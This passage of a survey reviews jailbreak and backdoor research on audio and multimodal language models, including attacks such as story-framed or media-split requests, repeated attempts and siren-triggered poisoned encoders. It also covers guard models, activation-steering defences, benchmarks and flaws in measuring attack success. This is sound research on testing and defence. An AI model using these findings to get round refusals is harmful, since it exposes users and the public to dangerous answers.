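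For the overlapping speech and the background sounds, however, an attack counts as successful when the model fails to say that the recording is harmful. Only the conversations test whether a model gives a harmful answer, and those attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time against the guard and 63.9% against Gemini. The harmless recordings may also have been easy, since none of the other nine models wrongly flagged more than 5% of them. The zero false alarms are therefore weak evidence of performance on borderline requests like those in JailbreakBench.

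SALMONN-Guard also worked against two kinds of spoken jailbreak that were not in its training data, with attack success rates of 0% and 3%. Yang and colleagues did not test it on the narrative or acoustic attacks from the ten-model comparison.

### Adjusting internal activations

The method in *SARSteer* steers a model's activations towards refusing. To find the right direction, the researchers process harmful recordings twice, once normally and once with a short written refusal added to the typed instruction. The difference between the average activations is

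$$v = \bar{h}(a,\,t+p) - \bar{h}(a,\,t),$$

where $a$ is the recording, $t$ the instruction and $p$ the written refusal. Adding $v$ directly would make the model refuse some harmless requests too. The method therefore finds the main directions $U$ along which activations vary for harmless requests, removes that part of $v$, and adds what is left to each activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(I - UU^\top)\,v.$$

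On Qwen2-Audio, this lowered attack success from 51.6% to 10.8% on one set of spoken requests and left general usefulness about the same. The researchers also paired each harmful request with a harmless look-alike, such as how to obtain an official bank statement instead of a fake one. Without a defence, the model refused 21.6% of the look-alikes. Two defensive prompts raised this to 36.0% and 63.6%. For their own method, the researchers give a score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. This score rose from 70% to 80%, which implies that the model refused at most 40% of the look-alikes.

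Steering with either of two directions computed from speech made Qwen2-Audio less safe, raising attack success to 84% or more. *SARSteer* attributes this to harmful and harmless recordings staying far apart at every layer, with no usable path between them. One direction may have failed for a simpler reason. It points from harmful requests towards harmless ones, so steering along it may make a dangerous request look acceptable to the model. That would fit Foo and Lee's results, but it does not explain why the other direction, computed from refused and answered requests, also failed.

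SPIRIT, developed by Djanibekov and colleagues, defends against computed noise by replacing some of the model's activations. They measured its 99% defence rate using the original clean recordings. When they used a noise remover instead, replacing 5% of the language model's activations did not change the quality of ordinary conversation, but the word error rate in transcription rose from 2.6% to 3.2%. SPIRIT also needs three times the usual computation. It should do little against narrative framing, because cleaning a recording does not remove the words of the story.

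### Safety training on audio

Developers can also address the cause directly by training the model on harmful recordings paired with refusals. One variation described by Feng and colleagues computes adversarial noise during training, so that the model learns to refuse despite it. Another generates artificial features that stand in for harmful recordings, which reduces the need to collect real ones. Both require retraining, which costs more than adding a guard or a prompt.

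SALMONN-Guard, an audio model fine-tuned to refuse, suggests how much such training can achieve. The fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 92.8% to 11.3%. But it produced a specialised guard, so the result does not show whether a general assistant could learn the same refusals and remain as useful. The AudioSafe experiments do not answer this question either, because they did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

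Qian and Li recommend that safety training include the same requests spoken in several ways. This would also help test their explanation that panicked speech gets past refusals because it is rare in safety training. If they are right, adding examples of it should restore most of the refusals.

### Screening a live conversation

A text service can hold a reply until a filter has checked the whole request and the whole answer. A voice assistant has to start talking soon after the user stops, and it cannot take back words the user has already heard.

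Suppose a guard needs $g$ seconds after the user stops talking, and the model needs $f$ seconds to produce its first sound. If the guard runs first, the user waits

$$g + f$$

seconds. If both start together, the wait is only $\max(g,f)$, but the service needs extra computing power and must discard the reply whenever the guard objects. The guard could also start while the user is still talking, but the first half of a dangerous request may sound harmless. Checking the reply as well means delaying speech that is ready to play. Nor can the service rely on a separate transcript, which in OpenAI's voice interface may arrive after the reply.

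Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield on complete recordings that averaged about five or six seconds, and it took 0.136 seconds per request. It saved time on the requests it blocked because the main model did not have to answer them. The tests did not include live conversation.

Qian and Li measured delays of 0.05 to 0.42 seconds for five defences on Qwen2-Audio. The fastest, adding random noise to the recording, reduced attack success from 46.3% to 14.7%. The slowest, SmoothGuard, which adds noise and combines the results, reduced it to 9.5%. Their own method, Pro-Guard, checks for dangerous wording and unusual delivery, and also checks the model's response. It took 0.28 seconds, reduced attack success to 3.2% and refused 2.0% of harmless emotional speech. They describe these results as a pilot, and attackers who adapted to the defence raised the success rate to more than 10%.

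A delay of a quarter of a second may be acceptable in some voice services, but delays add up if an operator combines several defences. SPIRIT triples the computation, which would be harder to accommodate in a conversation.

### Results on closed models

Studies of closed models have used different attacks and definitions of success, so their results can't be used to rank the models. The dates below are those of the studies by Yang and colleagues (November 2025), Yu and colleagues (January 2026), Wang and colleagues (April 2026) and Qian and Li (July 2026).

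| Model | Study | Test | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2025 | Dangerous conversation with a typed question | 53.7 answered |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | Dangerous conversation with a typed question | 63.9 answered |
| GPT-4o Realtime | January 2026 | Spoken story, best of five styles | 57.9 answered |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | January 2026 | Spoken story, best of five styles | 88.7 answered |
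| Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | Plain spoken request | 7.9 not refused |
| GPT-4o audio preview | July 2026 | Same words, best of six deliveries | 15.8 answered |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | July 2026 | Same words, best of six deliveries | 21.2 answered |

Gemini 2.0 Flash answered most of the requests set in a story in one study, but about a fifth in another where the attacker changed only the delivery. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap suggests that clever wording is a greater threat to this model than an unusual voice.

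A model may also fail to refuse a jailbreak that it can recognise as unsafe. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash classified 78.4% of typed English jailbreaks as unsafe when asked, but refused only 17.4% when responding to them. Gemini 3 Pro and Flash are the newest closed models in these studies, so the results may not apply to the services companies run now.

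## Safety failures when sound and picture are combined

A user might send an assistant a photo of an outdoor pool and a sound clip recorded beside it, with thunder in the distance, and ask whether now is a good time for a swim. Answering yes would be dangerous, but a filter that checked the photo, the clip and the question separately would have no reason to block any of them.

In other cases the request is plainly harmful, and the model refuses it when it is typed but answers when part of it is given as sound or pictures. A user can exploit this just by changing the format, without computing noise like the sounds that made VideoLLaMA2 answer visual questions wrongly, and without using an unusual tone of voice.

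### Harm that no single part contains

Many tests described as cross-media contain harm in only one medium. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts image-text tests by which part is unsafe. In MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, a harmless typed instruction accompanies an image that contains the harmful content, so a good image filter could catch it. In SIUO, the text and the image are each safe, and only the combination is unsafe.

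SIUO examples are rare in safety data. *CSR-Bench* (2026) searched about 80,000 samples in SPA-VL, a safety dataset of images and text, for pairs that were harmless alone but harmful together, and found 40. A model trained on such data gets almost no practice at recognising combined harm. Listing the dangerous combinations in advance is also infeasible, because 1,000 kinds of picture, 1,000 sounds and 1,000 questions make a billion combinations.

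### The same request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models treat the same harmful request the same way in different media. It has 23,328 test cases, made by turning each of 972 requests from existing tests into 24 versions. Four versions use one medium, eight use two, and 12 combine text and speech with an image or video. The images and videos show a generated scene, written words or both, and some of the speech has background noise.

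The versions with three media repeat the harmful content in sound and picture, so a model that understands either one has enough information to refuse. They therefore test consistency, but do not test for harm that arises only when sound and picture are combined.

A model that fails to understand a request may give a harmless answer by accident. To exclude such cases, Pan and colleagues first had each model describe the input, and scored only the inputs it understood. If $a$ is the share of those that got a harmful answer and $r$ the share refused, the safety score is

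$$S = \frac{(1-a)(1+0.5\,r)}{1.5}.$$

The consistency score is $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $S$ across the 24 versions. Both scores have a maximum of 1. Five language models judged the answers by majority vote and agreed with human judges on harmfulness 89.6% of the time.

| Model | One medium | Two media | Three media | Worst version | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
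| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 (sound, text) | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 (image, sound, text) | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.49 (image, sound, text) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.37 (sound, text) | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.52 (image, sound, text) | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 (image, text) | 0.42 |
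| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 (image, sound, text) | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 (image, sound, text) | 0.77 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 (video, sound, text) | 0.58 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.19 (image, text) | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 (image, sound, text) | 0.83 |

Every model scored lower with more media, but the average score fell more from one medium to two (0.16) than from two to three (0.06). Seven of the 11 models did worst on a version with three media, but half of the versions have three media, so five or six models would do so by chance. Seven models also refused requests more often with three media than with two. The evidence that sound and picture together are worse than either one with text is therefore fairly weak.

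The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent. Its rates for three media, 27.5% harmful answers and 63.5% refusals, give a safety score of about 0.64, not the reported 0.75. Averaging over versions could explain a small gap but is unlikely to explain one this large. Judged by harmful answers alone, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was much safer, at 11.3%.

A high consistency score can also mislead, since Unified-IO2 scored highest by being unsafe in every version of a request. The least safe version matters most when a user is trying to get past a refusal. If a request succeeds with probability $p_k$ in version $k$, a user who tries every version succeeds with probability at least $\max_k p_k$. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 5.9% of requests in one medium, but to 50.8% when noisy speech accompanied text.

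*MMAligner* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer commercial models. Turning typed requests into multimodal ones with the same meaning lowered the refusal rate by 26 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Splitting a request, and training against it

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each harmful request so that the typed part referred to something named only in an accompanying picture or sound. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B refused more than 90% of the same requests when they were complete in a single medium, whether typed, spoken or shown as writing on a plain background. It refused about 75% of the split requests, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused about 50% of them.

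They attribute the drop purely to the interaction between media, but splitting also forces the model to work out what the typed part refers to. Testing a version split into two pieces of text would show how much of the drop comes from that extra step.

Safety training in one medium partly carries over to others. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned MiniCPM-o 2.6 on VLGuard, a safety dataset with images and text but no sound. The model's safety score rose from 0.29 to 0.78 for image and text, from 0.40 to 0.74 for sound and text, and from 0.28 to 0.65 for all three. Its accuracy on OmniBench, a test of general ability, fell only from 44.8% to 43.7%. The model still gave harmful answers to a quarter of the requests that combined all three media. Converting the training data to match each combination of media helped a little, but the improvement was smallest for all three.

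### Misjudging whole scenes

A model that treats every combination of sound and picture as suspect will refuse harmless requests. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests both for this error and for missed dangers, using 1,196 scenes. Each scene consists of a still image, a sound clip and a written remark, and the model must classify the situation as safe or unsafe. Almost every unsafe scene has a safe counterpart that differs in one or two details. The abstract gives the total as 1,196 pairs, but the detailed figures show 596 pairs and four single scenes.

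The table averages the results over physical harm, social harm, crime and property damage. A model that guessed at random would be right half the time.

| Model | Safe scenes flagged as unsafe (%) | Unsafe scenes missed (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 27 | 44 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 29 | 64.4 |
| InternOmni | 39 | 35 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42 | 34 | 61.9 |
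| AnyGPT | 22 | 58 | 59.8 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 42 | 42 | 58.1 |
| OmniVinci | 67 | 22 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 32 | 57 | 55.2 |

The two errors, missing unsafe scenes and flagging safe ones, were equally common overall, at about 40% each, but individual models tended to make one more than the other. Social harm was especially difficult. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B missed 77% of unsafe social scenes, while InternOmni flagged 71% of the safe ones.

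The models often based their classification on one alarming detail. In one scene, a driver receives a text message and uses voice commands. The benchmark labels this safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Qwen models classified it as unsafe because of the message. Gemini's answer cited concerns about divided attention, which many road safety experts would share, so some of these false alarms may be due to debatable labels.

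To find out why models fail, Luong and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with the conditions that decide each label. The reasoning covered fewer than half of those conditions in every category. The models tended to describe the setting, such as a professional office, and leave out what made the content unsafe, such as a dismissive tone. However, the judge that scored this coverage agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.52), and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B covered fewer conditions than the 7B version but was more accurate.

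Telling models the deciding conditions in words did not solve the problem. Three models then recognised at least 98% of unsafe scenes, but the share of safe scenes they flagged also rose by 17 to 46 percentage points. In another test, the models received the full scene and both rules from the pair, and only had to decide which rule fitted. Their accuracy was only 65% to 74%, so improving perception alone would evidently not be enough.

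All of the scenes are synthetic, and the models label situations instead of answering requests, so the results don't show how often the models would give dangerous advice in a conversation.

### What shifts inside the model

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that refusals weaken for inputs other than text because sound and pictures move the model's internal activations away from the region where its text-based safety training works well.

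At each layer, they compute a refusal direction $r$ much as Foo and Lee did, but by comparing typed harmful requests that the model refused with ones it answered. They then compare the same request in text and in other media, and average the differences to get $d$. Finally, they remove the part of $d$ that lies along $r$:

$$g = d - \frac{d\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r.$$

What remains, $g$, is the drift that the other media cause, apart from any direct change in the tendency to refuse.

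To measure the effect on safety, they group harmful inputs by amount of drift. Within each group, they measure how clearly the refused requests separate from the answered ones along $r$, using the silhouette coefficient, which runs from -1 to 1 and is high when two sets are distinct. In the three open models they tested, separation fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased.

This much is only correlation. Inputs with more drift also differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to read.

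The researchers then intervened by subtracting some of the drift from each activation $h$:

$$h' = h - \lambda g.$$

Larger values of $\lambda$ generally led to fewer unsafe answers. Since $g$ is perpendicular to $r$, the subtraction does not directly add refusal signal at that layer. The signal still grew in later layers, much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. This is evidence of a causal effect, at least in these three models.

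It does not show that drift is the main cause. Guo and colleagues report no control in which they subtracted a random direction of the same size to test whether any disturbance has a similar effect. However, small corrections sometimes improved accuracy on ordinary tasks, which random damage would be unlikely to do.

Drift also does not explain why combining media would be less safe than using one. Before correction, attacks succeeded 82% to 86% of the time with images, but only 13% to 43% with the full combination of media. These success rates include every request that the model understood and did not refuse, even if its answer was harmless, so they cannot be compared with the harmful-answer rates in *Omni-SafetyBench*.

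Wang, Li and colleagues place more emphasis on the strength of the refusal signal. Like Foo and Lee, they measured the signal as the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It was only 45% to 72% as strong for requests split between media as for typed ones. Its direction changed less, and they attribute 88% of the variation in the signal to strength. The signal built up normally through the first 12 layers, then dropped abruptly and recovered only partly.

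Both groups found that harmful requests become harder to tell apart from harmless ones along a direction learned from text, but their results for images differ. Wang, Li and colleagues found that requests written out in an image kept a strong refusal signal, whereas Guo and colleagues found the greatest drift in images. The pictures used may partly explain the difference, because a generated scene is less like text than writing on a plain background is.

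### What the correction achieves and costs

A fixed correction strong enough to stop most attacks can also damage ordinary performance. Guo and colleagues therefore designed ReGap, which chooses between a weaker and a stronger correction for each input. It first applies a small test correction and measures how far the activations move towards refusal. A large movement suggests a harmful request, so ReGap uses the stronger correction.

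| Model | Attack success rate before (%) | Attack success rate after (%) | OmniBench accuracy before (%) | OmniBench accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 65.7 | 20.8 | 32.4 | 34.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 64.1 | 27.8 | 47.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 54.5 | 27.5 | 48.8 | 49.6 |

Accuracy on separate tests of images and sound changed by at most two points. By comparison, pushing Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's activations directly towards refusal cut attack success to 3.3% but reduced its OmniBench accuracy to 15.0%. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) suggests why direct steering reduces accuracy so much. Refusal directions learned from text also work for images and video, but some features of those media point towards refusal even when the content is safe.

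ReGap's results varied across media. It reduced MiniCPM-o 4.5's attack success rate from 72.6% to 63.0% for video, and the reported rate for sound with text fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. The second result conflicts with the explanation, because the test flags 99% of harmful sound-with-text inputs as harmful, and the settings listed for this model apply no correction to flagged inputs. Either the published settings are wrong or something other than the correction caused the improvement.

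With ReGap, the model must run two extra partial passes before it starts to answer. Average response time rose by 26% on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B but fell by 36% on Qwen3-Omni, probably because refusals are shorter than full answers. Generating each token was 4% to 11% slower. As with the other defences that adjust activations, customers of a closed service cannot add ReGap themselves. The accuracy tests used ordinary questions, so they provide little evidence about how often the model refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

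### Guard models for several media

Some guard models screen all the media together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, tested general models and dedicated guards on about 184,000 inputs from 37 sources. The safety score measures how well a guard detects harmful inputs. Utility is the share of ordinary questions it lets through, and reliability is how rarely it flags harmless inputs designed to cause false alarms. The balanced score is the geometric mean of the three, so a guard cannot make up for frequent false alarms simply by blocking more. These are selected results out of 100, with some balanced scores calculated from the other columns:

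| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni, fine-tuned as a guard | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, unmodified | 73.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 80.3 | 34.5 | 12.3 | 32.3 |

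The top two are general models not specially trained as guards. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes its guard as the state of the art. The guard detects many harmful inputs, but its 7B version also flagged 37% of ordinary spoken questions and 47% of ordinary questions about videos.

Guard models caught an average of 93% of harmful inputs in which video, sound and text repeated the same harm, but only 42% of those that used video alone. The video-only average falls to 31% without two models that flagged nearly every video, and about half of the blank ones.

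Harm that arises only from the combination of inputs was even harder to detect. On SIUO, which pairs safe text with safe images, the average detection rate was 39%. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B detected 73% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71%, while OmniGuard-7B, the dedicated guard with the best balanced score, detected 8%. SIUO has no sound, so it does not test cases like the thunder at the pool.

The wording of the instructions caused many of the false alarms. The tests paired harmless pictures, sounds and videos with harmless instructions of a kind common in jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. On average, the guards flagged 46% of these inputs with images, 39% with video and 29% with sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 59% of the inputs with video. A request for the steps in a cooking video could therefore trigger a guard.

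Fine-tuning raised safety scores but lowered reliability scores by nearly as much. Qwen3-Omni gained almost 14 points in safety and lost 12 in reliability, so its balanced score barely changed. MiniCPM-o 4.5 gained 32 points in safety and lost 31 in reliability. An operator who reports only the share of harmful inputs caught would count both results as improvements.

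## How the literature classifies and measures these weaknesses

Researchers classify attacks on audio models in at least three ways, and each treats the following attack differently: someone publishes a poisoned speech encoder that works normally until it receives the sound of a siren, and a developer builds an audio model on it.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the poisoned encoder goes | What has no place of its own |
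|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Type of attack: adversarial, backdoor or jailbreak | Backdoors, under tampering with training | Prompt injection, flaws in decoding software |
| Feng and colleagues | What the attacker changes: words, voice, signal or internal features | Nowhere, except through its trigger | Tampering with training, video |
| Vassilev and colleagues | The attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and the stage of development | Model poisoning, a supply-chain attack | The medium, the component |

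### Where a poisoned encoder belongs

Wen and colleagues group the closest published example, an attack on encoders by Yun and colleagues, with backdoors that require control of training. Their grouping isn't always consistent. The aliasing backdoor also alters a pretrained model and needs no training data, but they discuss it with attacks that design poisoned examples. They define a backdoor as something a model learns in training, but they also list MagBackdoor as one, which uses a magnetic field to inject voice commands through a loudspeaker.

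Feng and colleagues classify only jailbreaks, so it is reasonable that they have no category for poisoned weights. When they mention backdoors, they sort them by trigger. For example, they cite the AudioSafe experiments in their discussion of accent and emotion. Sorted this way, the poisoned encoder would go in the signal layer, next to ordinary background noise, because its trigger is a siren, and the classification would not show that someone had altered the weights.

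The layers also overlap. Speaking rate belongs to the acoustic layer when a speech synthesiser generates faster speech, and to the signal layer when software speeds up a finished recording. Translating a request changes its words, but the experiments treat language as an acoustic property. Still, the layers are useful for choosing defences, since a filter that checks only a transcript can't detect a change in the voice or signal.

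The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fits the encoder best. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for a third-party model built to misbehave, then classify the attack by the attacker's goal. An encoder that stops a voice assistant from working compromises its availability. One that makes a model report an emotion the attacker chose compromises its integrity, and one that makes a model give dangerous answers enables misuse. NIST still lists the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy as final.

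This scheme is deliberately independent of the medium, so it doesn't distinguish a siren used as a trigger from a written trigger word. It also doesn't separate encoder, connector and language model, although the component study by Fortier and colleagues found that a backdoor's survival depends partly on where it is in the model. The scheme has separate branches for predictive and generative AI, and lists evasion (altering an input to make a model err) only under predictive AI. To classify a soundtrack that makes VideoLLaMA2, a generative model, answer questions wrongly, a reader has to borrow the term from the predictive branch.

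Describing the encoder accurately requires parts of all three schemes: model poisoning plants a backdoor in the encoder, and a background sound triggers it.

### What the 2025 survey covers

The survey by Wen and colleagues appeared in June 2025 and is the broadest of the three on audio and video attacks. Its title emphasises multimodal models, but most entries in its tables concern older systems:

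| Attack type | Entries | Entries aimed at large language models | Entries involving video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Backdoor | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| Jailbreak | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Most of the remaining entries target speech recognisers, speaker identification systems and classifiers. A successful attack on one of these systems does not show that a language model is vulnerable. A classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, so an attacker only has to push an input across one boundary. In an audio language model, the altered features have to pass through a connector and a language model, which writes free text. Wen and colleagues write that simple perturbations often fail against multimodal language models.

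The older attacks are better treated as things to test. When Lin and colleagues tested several acoustic triggers on audio language models, emotion almost always worked and volume rarely did. Some older results are more directly relevant because audio models reuse the component that was attacked. For example, the survey describes a backdoor in Whisper that links everyday sounds to chosen phrases.

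The survey is weaker on defences. None of the 13 defences in its table is listed as protecting a large language model. It also states that no defences against jailbreaks existed. Feng and colleagues have since reviewed defences based on guard models, noise, steering of internal activations and safety training on audio. One of the noise defences they cite dates from 2024, so the statement was already too strong when the survey appeared.

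### What counts as a success

Studies of all these attacks report an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same thing. Wen and colleagues count how often a backdoor's trigger produces the attacker's chosen output, and how often a jailbroken model's answer breaks the safety rules. For adversarial perturbations, they count any wrong answer in their text but only the answer the attacker wanted in their formula. If an altered soundtrack makes a model answer 60 of 100 questions wrongly, and only 10 of those wrong answers are the ones the attacker wanted, the rate is 60% by the text and 10% by the formula.

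Studies also differ in which attempts they include in their success rates. Hussain and colleagues left out questions that the model already got wrong, and Chen and colleagues sent commercial agents only recordings that had worked on the researchers' own copy. Neither rate gives the chance that a new attack will succeed on a random recording.

The term "black-box" also covers attacks with very different levels of access. Wen and colleagues apply it to ZQ-Attack, which never queries its target; Occam, which sees only the target's final answers; and T-NES, which uses the probabilities the target returns. An operator could hinder T-NES by withholding those probabilities, but this would not affect the other two. Vassilev and colleagues call results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods.

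### Judges disagree about the same answers

Measuring an attack's success also requires deciding whether the model's answer is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge.

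They then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two text models under one attack. The judges agreed unanimously on 928 answers, nearly all of them failed attacks. But the 112 disputed answers included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had marked as successful attacks. High overall agreement can therefore hide disagreement about most of the successful attacks.

Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

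| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator did not count, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The first author alone produced the human figures, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. Larger differences depended less on the choice of judge. All eight judges found a second attack far more effective than the first, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

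Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how such errors distort comparisons. If a share $s$ of attacks truly succeed, and a judge recognises a share $t$ of the successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, the expected attack success rate is

$$ts + f(1-s).$$

Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each of two models. On the first, the judge counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second looks much less safe.

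Feng and colleagues did check their judge against human annotators, and agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.86 for attack success and 0.81 for refusals of benign requests. But they don't report agreement separately for each of their ten models, so they can't rule out this kind of distortion in the comparisons between models.

The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about politics that an earlier study had used as examples of banned content. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case, so a high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

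### How repeated attempts raise the rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, all ten attempts fail with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so at least one succeeds about 40% of the time. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A study that allows ten attempts can therefore report a success rate eight times as high as a study that allows only one, even with the same model and attack.

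Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks had measured their success differently. One scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the second got only one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. They also sent harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and it gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

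*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. It also raises the possibility that some of the extra successes are incoherent answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would report a false success for 39% of requests after 50 independent attempts.

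### Why real attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts usually use the same request, and some requests are much more likely to be answered than others. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 5%, but after ten attempts only 33% of the requests have succeeded, not the 40% expected if every request had a 5% chance each time. If one request in 20 always succeeds and the rest never do, repetition doesn't raise the rate.

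*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by letting the chance of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For many attempts, the share of requests that have still not succeeded is roughly

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

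where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an attacker must make four times as many attempts to halve that share. With independent attempts at 5%, going from ten attempts to 40 would cut it from 60% to 13%.

Even this model can be too smooth to fit the observed success rates. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts, so its analysis needed a separate group for requests with no chance of success.

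The audio results were far lower than the simple formula predicts. In tests by Feng and colleagues, plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 77% of the time, but trying 20 altered versions of each recording succeeded only 22.3% of the time. Part of the gap could be because some alterations made a recording less effective.

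Their models were also set to choose the most likely next word every time, so resending the same recording should produce the same answer. Many services add some randomness, and a user might get a harmful answer by simply repeating the request, which these tests would not detect. Attackers can also learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt, as in the 30-round attack by Yu and colleagues, so their chance of success may rise with each attempt.

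The right way to count successful attacks depends on the attacker. Someone jailbreaking a model in their own conversation needs only one success. A third party who hides a command in a podcast may get only one chance with each listener, so the single-attempt success rate matters more. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter measure that counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 0.1%.

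### What no successes in 100 attempts can show

The same formula shows that a small test can easily miss rare failures. Qwen3-Omni answered none of the 100 plain harmful requests from Feng and colleagues. If its true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent requests. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 such requests a day would answer almost 300.

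*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines such rare failures and notes that a larger test reduces uncertainty about how the model responds to requests like those tested, but doesn't show how it would respond to other kinds of requests.

### Small models, synthetic voices and digital files

Much of the evidence on audio comes from small open models, including the ten that Feng and colleagues compared and the 13 that Chen and colleagues attacked with AudioHijack. Small models need little computing power, and the ten-model comparison took about 81 hours on consumer graphics cards.

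Results from small models can't be assumed to hold for large ones. In both families that Feng and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger model had the higher average attack success rate, at 54% against 42% for Voxtral and 27% against 5% for MOSS-Audio. Over-refusal partly explains the smaller MOSS-Audio model's low rate. Yet Qwen3-Omni, the largest of the ten models tested, had a rate of only 14%. Commercial services may also add filters that these tests did not include.

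The speech was synthetic too, so it lacked the hesitations and rephrasing of people talking. Feng and colleagues used Whisper to check that the altered recordings were intelligible, and made new ones when it transcribed too many words incorrectly. This check prevents a model from looking safe merely because it misunderstood the request, but it also excludes the mumbled, distorted or interrupted speech that a real service receives.

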